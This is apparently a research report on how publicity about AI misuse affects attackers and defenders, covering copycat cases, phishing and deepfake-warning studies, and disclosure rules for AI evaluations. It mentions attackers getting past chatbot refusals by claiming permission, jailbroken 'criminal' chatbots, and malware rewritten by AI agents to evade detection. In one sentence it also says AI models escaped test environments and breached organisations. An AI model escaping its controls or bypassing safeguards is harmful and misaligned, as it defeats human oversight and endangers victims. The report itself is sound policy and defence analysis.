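In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 26 researchers described how people might misuse AI over the following years. Some scenarios are short stories, including one in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The table lists five of the scenarios and gives a prominent early real case for four of them, though there may have been earlier ones.

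| Scenario | Early case | Time after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a real person's voice | Fraud against a British energy company, March 2019 | 1 year |
| Impersonating someone on a video call | Fraud against the engineering company Arup, January 2024 | 6 years |
| Automating dealings with extortion victims | Data-theft campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025 | 7½ years |
| Automating most of a break-in | Espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 | 7½ years |
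| Using a service robot to assassinate someone | None known | |

Nobody has publicly linked any of these cases to the report, and they seem to have appeared when the technology made them possible. Companies were already selling synthetic speech in 2018, and the voice fraud came a year later. AI models became able to run most of a break-in only in 2025. The researchers also noted that some of their scenarios were already happening on a small scale, and that Islamic State had used hobbyist drones in attacks. Criminals could have learned from the same events the researchers did.

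This is weak evidence that the report had no influence. Someone who got an idea from it in 2018 might have had to wait years for the technology, and police rarely ask the fraudsters they catch what they have read. Under Surette's criteria, a crime that resembles an earlier portrayal counts as a copycat crime only if there is evidence that the offender saw that portrayal.

The researchers also predicted that AI could make people more willing to attack, because it lets them stay anonymous and far from their victims. If they were right, a new tool can lead to more attempts even if nobody writes about it.

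### DeepNude and WormGPT

Publicity more clearly increased interest in DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The technology site Motherboard wrote about it on June 26, 2019, a few days after it went on sale. So many people visited the program's website that it went offline. The developer withdrew the program the next day, saying people were too likely to misuse it, but buyers already had copies, which they shared and modified. In 2020 the company Sensity found a bot on the messaging service Telegram that apparently used a version of the same software. The bot's users had publicly posted fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

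The timing is persuasive because the program was new and little known, and readers needed no skill to use it. But visitors included people who were just curious, and fake pornography made with AI had been spreading since 2017, so some users would probably have found another program anyway. The coverage may also have had a more lasting effect on developers by showing them how many people wanted such a product.

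WormGPT was a chatbot that its developer advertised to criminals as free of the usual safeguards. The security company SlashNext described it in July 2023, and the story received wide coverage. Within two weeks someone was advertising a rival called FraudGPT, and other sellers soon offered products with similar names. Several appear to have been ordinary chatbots with instructions for getting around their safeguards, and others may not have existed. Fraudsters also set up fake WormGPT sites to take money from would-be buyers.

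The developer closed WormGPT that August and blamed the media attention. Publicity therefore helped end the original product, but it also made the name valuable to imitators, some of whom were still using it in 2025. The number of imitators is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because a criminal who pays for a chatbot that doesn't exist gets no help from it. Many of the customers presumably wanted to write fraudulent emails, which they could already do without AI. ChatGPT had also made chatbots famous eight months earlier, so the idea of a criminal version was not obscure.

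### PromptLock

Records of misuse can also mistakenly include research. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known ransomware powered by AI. ESET had seen no attacks with it and thought it might be a proof of concept, but many news reports presented it as a new criminal tool. PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service while testing it.

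PromptLock was a university's demonstration of a capability, so anyone who counted it as an attack would have wrongly recorded it as evidence of actual misuse. The news reports also gave criminals the false impression that one of them had already succeeded with the method, which may encourage them more than learning that a university had tried it. Holden found that only successful hijackings led to further attempts, which gives some reason to worry about this kind of error.

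However, criminals had thought of using AI for ransomware before ESET announced PromptLock. The day after the announcement, Anthropic reported that a person with little technical skill had used Claude to develop ransomware and had been selling it since at least January.

### CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX

Security testers use software that tries to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. In newer versions, AI agents do most of this testing. CyberStrikeAI, one such tool, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025, and few people ran it until early 2026, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Use CyberStrikeAI Tool to Hit Fortinet FortiGate Devices*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru saw 21 servers running it between January 20 and February 26. Amazon disclosed in February that an attacker using AI had compromised more than 600 network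 devices in 55 countries, and in March the press linked CyberStrikeAI to that campaign. News about the tool's misuse therefore can't explain why the first attackers adopted it, although the news may have attracted others.

The cybersecurity company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and withdrew the free version on November 26 because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that people had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub and that some independent copies were still available. ThreatBook now offers a closed version only to companies whose identity it has verified.

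Better figures are available for ARTEX, a similar tool that a Chinese developer released in August 2026. gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) reports that the FBI traces attacks with it back to at least that month. The developer withdrew the tool on October 8 and said, in a statement quoted in Cox's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), that criminals had misused it against the developer's intentions.

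The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 831 appeared before ARTEX was withdrawn. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so nearly 800 must have appeared between the start of September and October 8.

| Period in 2026 | New ARTEX control panels a week |
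|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 |
| September 1 to October 8 | About 150 on average |
| After October 8 | 900 to 1,300 |

The number of new panels had therefore grown at least fifteenfold before the developer withdrew the original tool, and it grew roughly sevenfold afterwards. Security companies had already linked the tool to attacks by October 8, so publicity may have contributed to both increases. But a useful free program can also spread by recommendation, and an English translation that appeared on the day of the withdrawal made the tool accessible to many more people just as its misuse became better known.

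Later warnings may have helped ARTEX spread further. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, gave advice on defending against such tools, and the FBI issued an alert on November 13. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks. Defenders needed this information, but it would also be useful to anyone choosing a hacking tool. On November 20, people were copying the English version on GitHub about once every two minutes. General news coverage such as ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), from December 4, came too late to explain any of the growth in Intezer's count.

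The figures also measure installations rather than attacks. Many of the panels belong to researchers, and publicity would encourage researchers to install the tool too. A panel that moves to a new address counts twice. Half of the panels stayed online for eight days or less, which suggests that many people were only trying the tool. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes an earlier count of more than 1,400 copies, at least a tenth of which ran alongside other malicious tools. The true share of attackers could be much higher, but such a count provides no reliable way to work it out.

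The count also cannot show whether these people were new to hacking. Someone who switches from CyberStrikeAI to ARTEX adds a panel to the count but may attack the same targets as before.

### How attackers learn methods

Attackers sometimes leave better evidence by accident. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected logs of requests that attackers had typed into AI programming tools and then exposed online. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that attackers mainly used the tools to write malicious software, expand criminal campaigns and search for software flaws. Skilled attackers achieved far more than beginners. When a model refused a request, attackers could often get past the refusal by saying they had permission.

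These logs are more trustworthy than an interview after an arrest, because the attackers wrote them while working and had no reason to blame a film or an article. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that a French-speaking hacker of modest skill used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The hacker scanned 9,180 computers and stole data from 54 of them (0.6%). This is evidence that published technical information helped the hacker carry out the attack, but it doesn't show that the information, or any news about AI, made this person decide to steal passwords.

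Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how attackers used its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and none depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly reduced the labour involved. An article with a new attack idea would therefore have added little to most of these operations.

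The attackers had many other ways to learn. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. A criminal associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters apparently collected reports of software flaws that researchers had submitted for rewards. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they no longer detected it. One person in a separate propaganda operation was preparing a course to teach others to use AI in the same way.

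The espionage campaign of September 2025 comes closest to testing the effect of publicity. Anthropic published an account of it that November, and ten months later reported that the campaign's method of letting AI run the attack had spread to every kind of attacker it had investigated, from governments to individuals. Some of them may have learned it from Anthropic's account or from the press coverage. But Anthropic attributes part of the spread to public tools that automate much of an attack, such as PentAGI, which was available before the November report. Better models would also have led more people to let AI run their attacks, whether or not they had read about someone else doing it.

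Another group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Publicity about the hacking abilities of unreleased models such as Claude Mythos Preview could have made those models more attractive to criminals, but no known message from the group confirms this.

Experts tend to emphasise improvements in AI models when explaining the recent increase in attacks. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an attacker whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from September 25. They succeeded at about 100 companies, and the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Fortune that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because AI tools had improved. At $50 per break-in, attackers have a strong incentive even without media encouragement.

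Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new, so its records are less likely to include attackers who copy a well-known method. Talos could study only people who left their logs exposed, and they may be less careful than other attackers.

### Violent offenders who consulted chatbots

Police and courts have described several violent offenders who used chatbots. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot on the app Replika, which encouraged him. At his sentencing in 2023, the court heard that he wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919 and that the *Star Wars* films had influenced him. Publicity about AI misuse is unlikely to have influenced him, because ChatGPT didn't exist at the time and there was little news about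 chatbots helping violent people.

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police announced on January 7 that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the news received wide coverage. Later that month, Guy Edward Bartkus asked an AI chatbot about explosives, according to an FBI complaint. In May, he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people.

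Bartkus could have got the idea of asking a chatbot from the Las Vegas coverage, but there is no public evidence that he saw it. Prosecutors said his accomplice had been buying explosive materials since 2022, which suggests that at least some of the preparation began long before that coverage. Even if it influenced him, it may only have led him to ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine.

According to chat records, the student accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there. The question suggests an interest in the public attention shootings receive more than in AI, which fits the older research on fame and imitation.

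The details made public in these cases include no mention of publicity about AI misuse as an inspiration. But detectives read chat histories to establish intent and identify accomplices, and they have little reason to ask how a suspect learned that a chatbot might help. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so an offender might have turned to it out of habit.

Timestamps in chat histories could provide the dated evidence of influence that Mohiyeddini recommends. Investigators would also need the user's browsing history, and a few such cases would not show how often such influence occurs.

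### Separating publicity from new capability

Attackers usually get access to a more capable model at about the same time as its developer publishes test results and journalists write about its dangers. If misuse then increases, the model and the publicity are both possible causes. The same problem arises with public hacking tools, because each new copy makes the tool easier to find and gives journalists more to report.

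Detection improves over the same period, so recorded misuse can rise even when actual misuse doesn't. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detection of the most dangerous users. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people misuse a model every three months. If the developer goes from catching 10% of them to catching 20%, recorded misuse doubles from 100 people to 200.

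An AI company could address both problems by choosing at random when to publish each method of misuse. Suppose it plans to describe 40 methods. It first warns likely targets about all of them in private, then publishes 20 chosen at random and holds back the other 20 for six months. It compares how many people use each set during those six months. A new model would affect both sets about equally. To keep detection constant, the company would search its stored records from the whole period with the same software.

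In the following example, the numbers are again invented.

| Methods | Users in the six months before | Users in the six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published immediately | 200 | 520 | 2.6 times |
| Published later | 200 | 400 | 2.0 times |

Without publication, use of the first set would probably also have doubled, to 400. Publication therefore increased it by 30%, or 120 people. The company could then check what those 120 had been doing before. If the total number of people misusing the model didn't change, publication had only led people to switch methods. If the total rose, publication had probably drawn in people who would otherwise not have misused the model.

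Forty methods might be too few, because one that became popular for unrelated reasons could account for the whole difference. Several companies would therefore need to combine their results. They would also have to exclude any warning the public needed immediately. Publicity about one method might encourage people to try methods in the delayed set, which would make the measured effect too small.

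The companies would also miss attackers who use models that anyone can download. According to the FBI, attackers who run ARTEX most often use Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's. The study would work only for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and hacking. Attempts at biological attacks are so rare that both sets of methods would probably have no users.

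## Do public warnings improve defences?

A public warning about AI misuse improves defences only if defenders act on it, for example if a legislature passes a useful law or a company installs a patch it had been putting off. Claims of this benefit need as much evidence as claims of harm, and where researchers have measured the benefit, it is often smaller than one might expect.

### Public attention and new laws

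Mass shootings offer a way to test whether publicity leads to action, because researchers have studied both the public's reaction and the laws that followed. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) compares internet searches, social media posts, petition signatures and donations just before and just after 44 public shootings between 2011 and 2021.

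After the ten shootings with the most news coverage, searches for "gun control" rose by an average of 2.18 standard deviations and searches for "gun rights" by 1.86. People also signed more petitions for gun control, but not for gun rights. After the 20 shootings with the least coverage, hardly anything changed. Coverage probably explains much of this difference, since few people outside the area would otherwise have heard of the attack. But the most heavily covered shootings also tended to have the most victims, so the severity of the attacks may explain some of the difference.

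The study measures the initial jump in searches but provides little evidence of how long it lasted. Reny and colleagues plot searches over a longer period for only one case, the 2018 shooting at Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. They describe an increase that lasted long after the attack, but the plot covers only the two months before and after it.

The surge in interest did not reliably lead to the laws that petitioners wanted. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that state gun laws became less restrictive after mass shootings. Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, but the clearest increase in enacted laws was in those that loosened restrictions in states with Republican-controlled legislatures.

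A warning may meet less resistance when the remedy is cheap and uncontroversial, as tamper-resistant packaging was after the Tylenol murders. It may need to reach only one influential person, as *WarGames* did with President Reagan. Rules for AI developers would impose costs on powerful companies, so a surge of public concern about AI misuse could easily fade before any were adopted.

### Training people to recognise phishing

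Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system. They compared four kinds of lesson with a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

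Over eight months, trained employees clicked on the emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group. The content of the email made a much larger difference. In the control group, fewer than 2% clicked on a fake request to reset a password, but 31% clicked on a fake notice about holiday policy. Most people also paid little attention to the lessons, over half of which ended within ten seconds.

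An attacker may need only one person to click. The control group's average click rate across the ten emails was about 14%. If 20 employees receive a phishing email and each independently has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 95%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces the chance of at least one click to 93%.

Ho and colleagues also cite a study in which employees who were given lessons did no better than those who were only sent emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. A news story about AI-written phishing could provide the same reminder, but there is little reason to expect a larger effect.

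Training might even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of simulated phishing at an American university. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson that followed made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Employees may have become bolder because nothing bad happened to them. But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking.

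The increase largely disappeared when the lesson used an emotional appeal or urged people to report suspicious emails. Reporting helps even after some colleagues have clicked, because it lets the security team respond quickly. A warning that gives people something specific to do may therefore help more than one that only describes the threat.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with continuous training of more than 1,300 employees reducing susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months. This fall is hard to interpret because the later emails may have been easier to recognise. The researchers used random allocation and statistical adjustments to reduce problems like this, but acknowledge that some of it remained. The San Diego trial is better evidence of the effect of training because it had an untrained control group.

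### Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake is an AI-made video or recording of someone appearing to say or do something they didn't. A warning that deepfakes exist could help people spot them or make people distrust everything. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor and others a deepfake with the same script. The table gives the share who thought the official was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

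| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The general warning didn't make people significantly more likely to say the video was fake, but it made them less sure of the official's guilt, even when the video was real. The specific warning worked better against the deepfake, although nearly half of those who received it still relied on the video. The specific warning also misled many people when Clark and Lewandowsky attached it to the real video.

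With about 40 people in each group, these percentages are imprecise. If they are roughly right, a general warning could easily do more harm than good. Suppose an average viewer watches 1,000 such videos, ten of which are fake. The warning would prevent two or three mistaken judgements based on fakes, but it would also lead the viewer to disregard about 75 real videos. If both mistakes are equally bad, the warning is worthwhile only when at least a quarter of the videos are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether.

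Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real political videos without helping them recognise fakes. Public figures can exploit this doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report evidence that politicians may gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake.

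Distrust of real recordings seems to be growing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that players of an online listening game correctly identified 72.7% of real voices in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026. Their accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. The game didn't test the effect of warnings, and people may have become more suspicious because they had encountered convincing fakes. The players were also volunteers, who may have differed between the two years.

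Practice may help more than warnings. Players learned after each recording whether they had been right, and accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds but 71% among those who had played more than 15. Some of that difference could be because less able players gave up. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes, so the results for information alone are mixed.

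The case for general suspicion is stronger with fraud. Someone who gets an urgent call from a relative asking for money can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. A public warning can teach this habit, which works even if the synthetic voice is a perfect imitation. If the call is real, checking delays help by a few minutes.

### The cyber warnings of 2026

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they asked business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse their response to an attack. They acknowledged that these measures "are not new".

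Two months later, more than 100 companies and other organisations signed an open letter. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that the leaders of Google and Microsoft also signed it. Crellin (2026) notes in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that AI models had recently escaped test environments and breached several organisations.

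OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency that takes priority over everything except critical operations. It asks security companies to give infrastructure operators practical help, and governments to fund essential services that can't afford to act. It asks AI companies to provide funding and access to their models, report flaws privately and make sure fixes work. The signatories set no deadlines and promised no specific sums, so they are hard to hold to account. Many of them sell AI or security products and would profit if organisations followed their advice.

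Defenders have done a great deal since June, but the warnings may not be the reason. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update. The previous record was from its June update, which came before the agencies' statement. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. It was responding to a list of its own weaknesses, which is much more useful than a general warning.

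Some signatories have done part of what they asked of AI and security companies. In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In November, OpenAI and Cisco released a free tool that blocks attacks on unpatched Linux systems, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). The tool could help organisations that can't interrupt a service to update it. All three companies might have done the same without the letter, and neither step is evidence that hospitals or water utilities are safer yet.

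The warnings probably did little to help attackers. They contain no technical details, and criminals were already using AI. The letter names hospitals as poorly protected, which could draw attackers' attention to them, but criminals were already attacking the health sector. Ho and colleagues cite US government figures of 460 ransomware incidents linked to large breaches of health data in 2023.

### Warning the people who can fix the problem

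A private warning can reach the owner of a weakness without alerting attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large American technology companies with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian companies without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

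The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, mainly because the number of disclosures rose rather than because attacks fell. If a company discloses 300 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit three either way, the share falls from 3% to 1%. Encouragingly, the many additional disclosures brought no detectable increase in exploitation.

These companies have large security teams. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and private warnings have helped them less. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, with only 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Anthropic's records may lag behind actual repairs, but not by enough to explain so few fixes.

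Public pressure is unlikely to help a maintainer who wants to fix a flaw but has hundreds of others to fix. Publishing the details would mainly expose users, and money or a tested patch would do more good. Pressure is more useful when the owner could fix the problem but would rather not pay for it. Early disclosure led software vendors to release patches sooner, but a researcher can often apply the same pressure through coordinated disclosure with a fixed publication date.

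Public warnings are also needed when nobody has a complete list of the people at risk, or when the people in charge have ignored their own specialists, as happened with computer security before *WarGames*. Security staff already knew the advice the agencies gave in June 2026, and the agencies probably repeated it in public to persuade executives to pay for the recommended measures. They didn't need to describe any particular attack to do that.

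### The cost of false alarms

Even a warning that is usually wrong can be worth acting on. Suppose an emergency repair costs $100,000 and prevents a $2 million loss if the warning is correct. The repair pays for itself if at least one warning in 20 is correct. But this assumes that the organisation has time to respond to every warning. If it receives 200 a week and can investigate only 20, each false warning it investigates may take the place of a real one.

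The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool, according to VulnCheck. The tool leaves much of the checking to maintainers, so its mistakes take up their time. About 1,654 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, nearly eight times the number marked as fixed.

Acting too quickly on a correct warning can also do damage. Hurried patching may have caused the November 2026 outages at the US Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere. An organisation that has just broken its own systems may be slower to install the next patch, even an urgent one.

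Researchers could reduce false alarms by sending a working demonstration with every report, so that maintainers could quickly confirm the flaw. But an attacker could use the demonstration if it leaked, which is a good reason to send it only to the people who will write the patch.

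## How the evidence applies to AI threat models, test results and demonstrations

Most rules for publishing AI threat models, test results and demonstrations concern technical details, so they mainly limit uplift. Few address how easy a publication makes an attack sound, although Zawahiri's message suggests this can matter a lot.

### Threat models

A threat model mainly affects how many people consider a method, because it names an attack and gives experts' reasons for fearing it. A reader with bad intent learns which of many possible attacks experts judge to be worth pursuing. If the threat model covers every step, it also spares the reader some of the work of combining scattered facts, which was part of the worry about the milk-supply paper.

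The closest evidence is that official warnings helped draw al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons, though the programme that followed failed. A research report reaches far fewer people than a defence secretary on television, but its readers can now ask an AI model to explain whatever they don't understand.

The biosecurity experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed disagree about whether discussing such threats does more harm than good. The most cautious points out that the possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the best-kept secrets of the early 1940s. This expert would withhold threat models, examples and even some broad categories of threat from the public unless there was no other way to reach the people who need them. Another is irritated by colleagues who find a worrying paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it.

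Others have seen secrecy do damage. One struggled even to define the problem when entering the field, because nobody would describe it. A second thinks that a few people have gained a great deal of influence by controlling sensitive information, and suspects that their threat models contain serious mistakes that outsiders can't correct. A third says that governments know of some dangerous DNA sequences that they won't disclose to the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, so those companies may not recognise a dangerous order.

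The expert who most favours openness decided to publicise the risks raised by the horsepox work because they were getting too little attention and because weaknesses that need money and political action rarely get fixed on their own. This expert also argues that capable adversaries have already read the literature, while incapable ones could do little with a new idea. The claim about incapable adversaries is weaker if AI can supply the skill they lack.

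Some of the disagreement comes from not specifying the audience. A screening company needs the list of sequences, but a legislator or a newspaper reader doesn't. Even critics of secrecy distinguish a conversation among specialists from a press release. But sharing only within vetted groups can leave out people who would benefit from the information. One expert had met many young researchers who worried about misuse of their own work and didn't know that anyone was studying the problem. A general public description could have reached them.

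The comparison with the atomic bomb is also out of date for the general idea of AI-enabled biological attacks, which is already public. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, includes expert-level help with biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. Another article making that general point adds little to what a hostile reader can already find, although one that picks out a single neglected method could add much more.

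The tone of publicity also matters. One of the experts thinks that stories about someone killing a billion people from a garage are far more inspiring than the reality, which is years of expensive work with a good chance of arrest. Zawahiri's message is consistent with this view. But realism discourages people only while the work remains hard, and a determined reader could learn which problems to solve from a detailed account of the obstacles. Saying that most attempts would fail, and roughly why, avoids most of that risk.

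### Test results and who gets to see them

Readers of a dangerous-capability evaluation learn whether AI has made an attack more feasible, so publishing the evaluation mainly affects how many of the people considering a method go on to try it. Readers may also learn which model helps most and whether its safeguards work. If the report explains how testers got dangerous answers out of the model, it can also raise the chance that an attempt succeeds.

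The closest evidence on publicizing a specific weakness in a model's safeguards comes from software flaws, where attacks started sooner after full disclosure. The hijacking studies may be more relevant to an overall finding that AI makes an attack easier, because only successful hijackings seemed to encourage others. If the same holds for AI, a result like Hong and colleagues' finding that about 95% of novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks should encourage very few people.

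The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests, from 2025, set out what each audience should normally see.

| Audience | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations | Outsiders can judge the result, with little added risk |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for improving a model's performance | Specialists can check and repeat the work |
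| Those responsible for safeguards | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets | The details could help someone misuse a particular model |

These are defaults, and the results can change them. A company would normally name the model it tested, but not if that would point attackers to one with a serious weakness. It could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The forum's experts didn't agree on whether to publish techniques for getting more out of a model. One compromise is to publish only how many hours the testers spent on such techniques.

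Because the tiers depend on the results, the public may see more detail about reassuring findings than about alarming ones. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company might publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts want the most openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a mistaken claim could lead to an unsafe release, and details of a test the model failed give attackers little help. But readers will learn to treat a sudden lack of detail as a bad sign. A company could partly avoid this by choosing its report format before running the test.

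Evaluators may withhold test questions to keep them from model developers as well as attackers. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default but notes that developers may train later models on any questions that become public, which would make future scores meaningless. Evaluators who withhold questions should say why, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the questions are dangerous or are only being kept for future tests.

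### How much companies report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns general advice about openness into 28 criteria that outsiders can use to grade a company's report. For example, the report must describe the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI ability that would make it possible. Its sample text describes a small group of novices with about $15,000. This description shows other researchers what the test is meant to measure while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

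A report should also include at least one test question. The writers remove the name of the disease agent and the laboratory steps but keep the form of the question and its difficulty compared with the rest of the test. A company loses no marks for omitting something it considers too dangerous to print if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

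Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong. All three researchers helped write the standard, although they asked the companies to comment on their assessments.

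Many of the missing details would have been safe to publish. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used a multiple-choice version that was easier than the one the test's designers later recommended. On the recommended version, o3 scored 44% and the earlier model 35%. OpenAI could have explained in one sentence how the answer format might affect the scores, and this would not have helped anyone make a weapon. Google's report left out human experts' scores, so readers couldn't easily see that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests.

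Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities are a harder case, because the Frontier Model Forum would restrict them to trusted networks. But concern about attackers can't explain most of the gaps. The comparison covers only three reports, all more than a year old, so practice may have changed.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models' biological abilities, publishes its own reports alongside the developers'. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot make it remove an unfavourable result. SecureBio withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by using a standard set of requests that models should refuse or by consulting outside experts. It also states whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

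This last practice is especially useful because it lets readers judge how much to rely on a conclusion without seeing the dangerous part. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an option in which a company confirms only that an independent review took place. Outsiders would not know what the reviewers found or whether the company had fixed any problems.

### What California and the European Union let companies remove

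SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

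Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. They send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to a state agency instead of publishing them, and those summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

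The law also includes a version of the counterfactual discovery argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a reasonable test of uplift, but it misses attention hazards, which involve facts that are already public.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say that the code is voluntary and that they expected only about five to 15 companies to fall under its risk obligations. Companies that sign agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries include high-level descriptions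 of test results and safeguards. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective.

Californian readers therefore get a better idea of what is missing, because the EU's rule on public summaries doesn't require a company to say what it removed. The European regulator can see more, because a company must give it a detailed description of the tests, their results and the safeguards on request, and must keep these records for at least ten years. Regulators elsewhere may face the same choice, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

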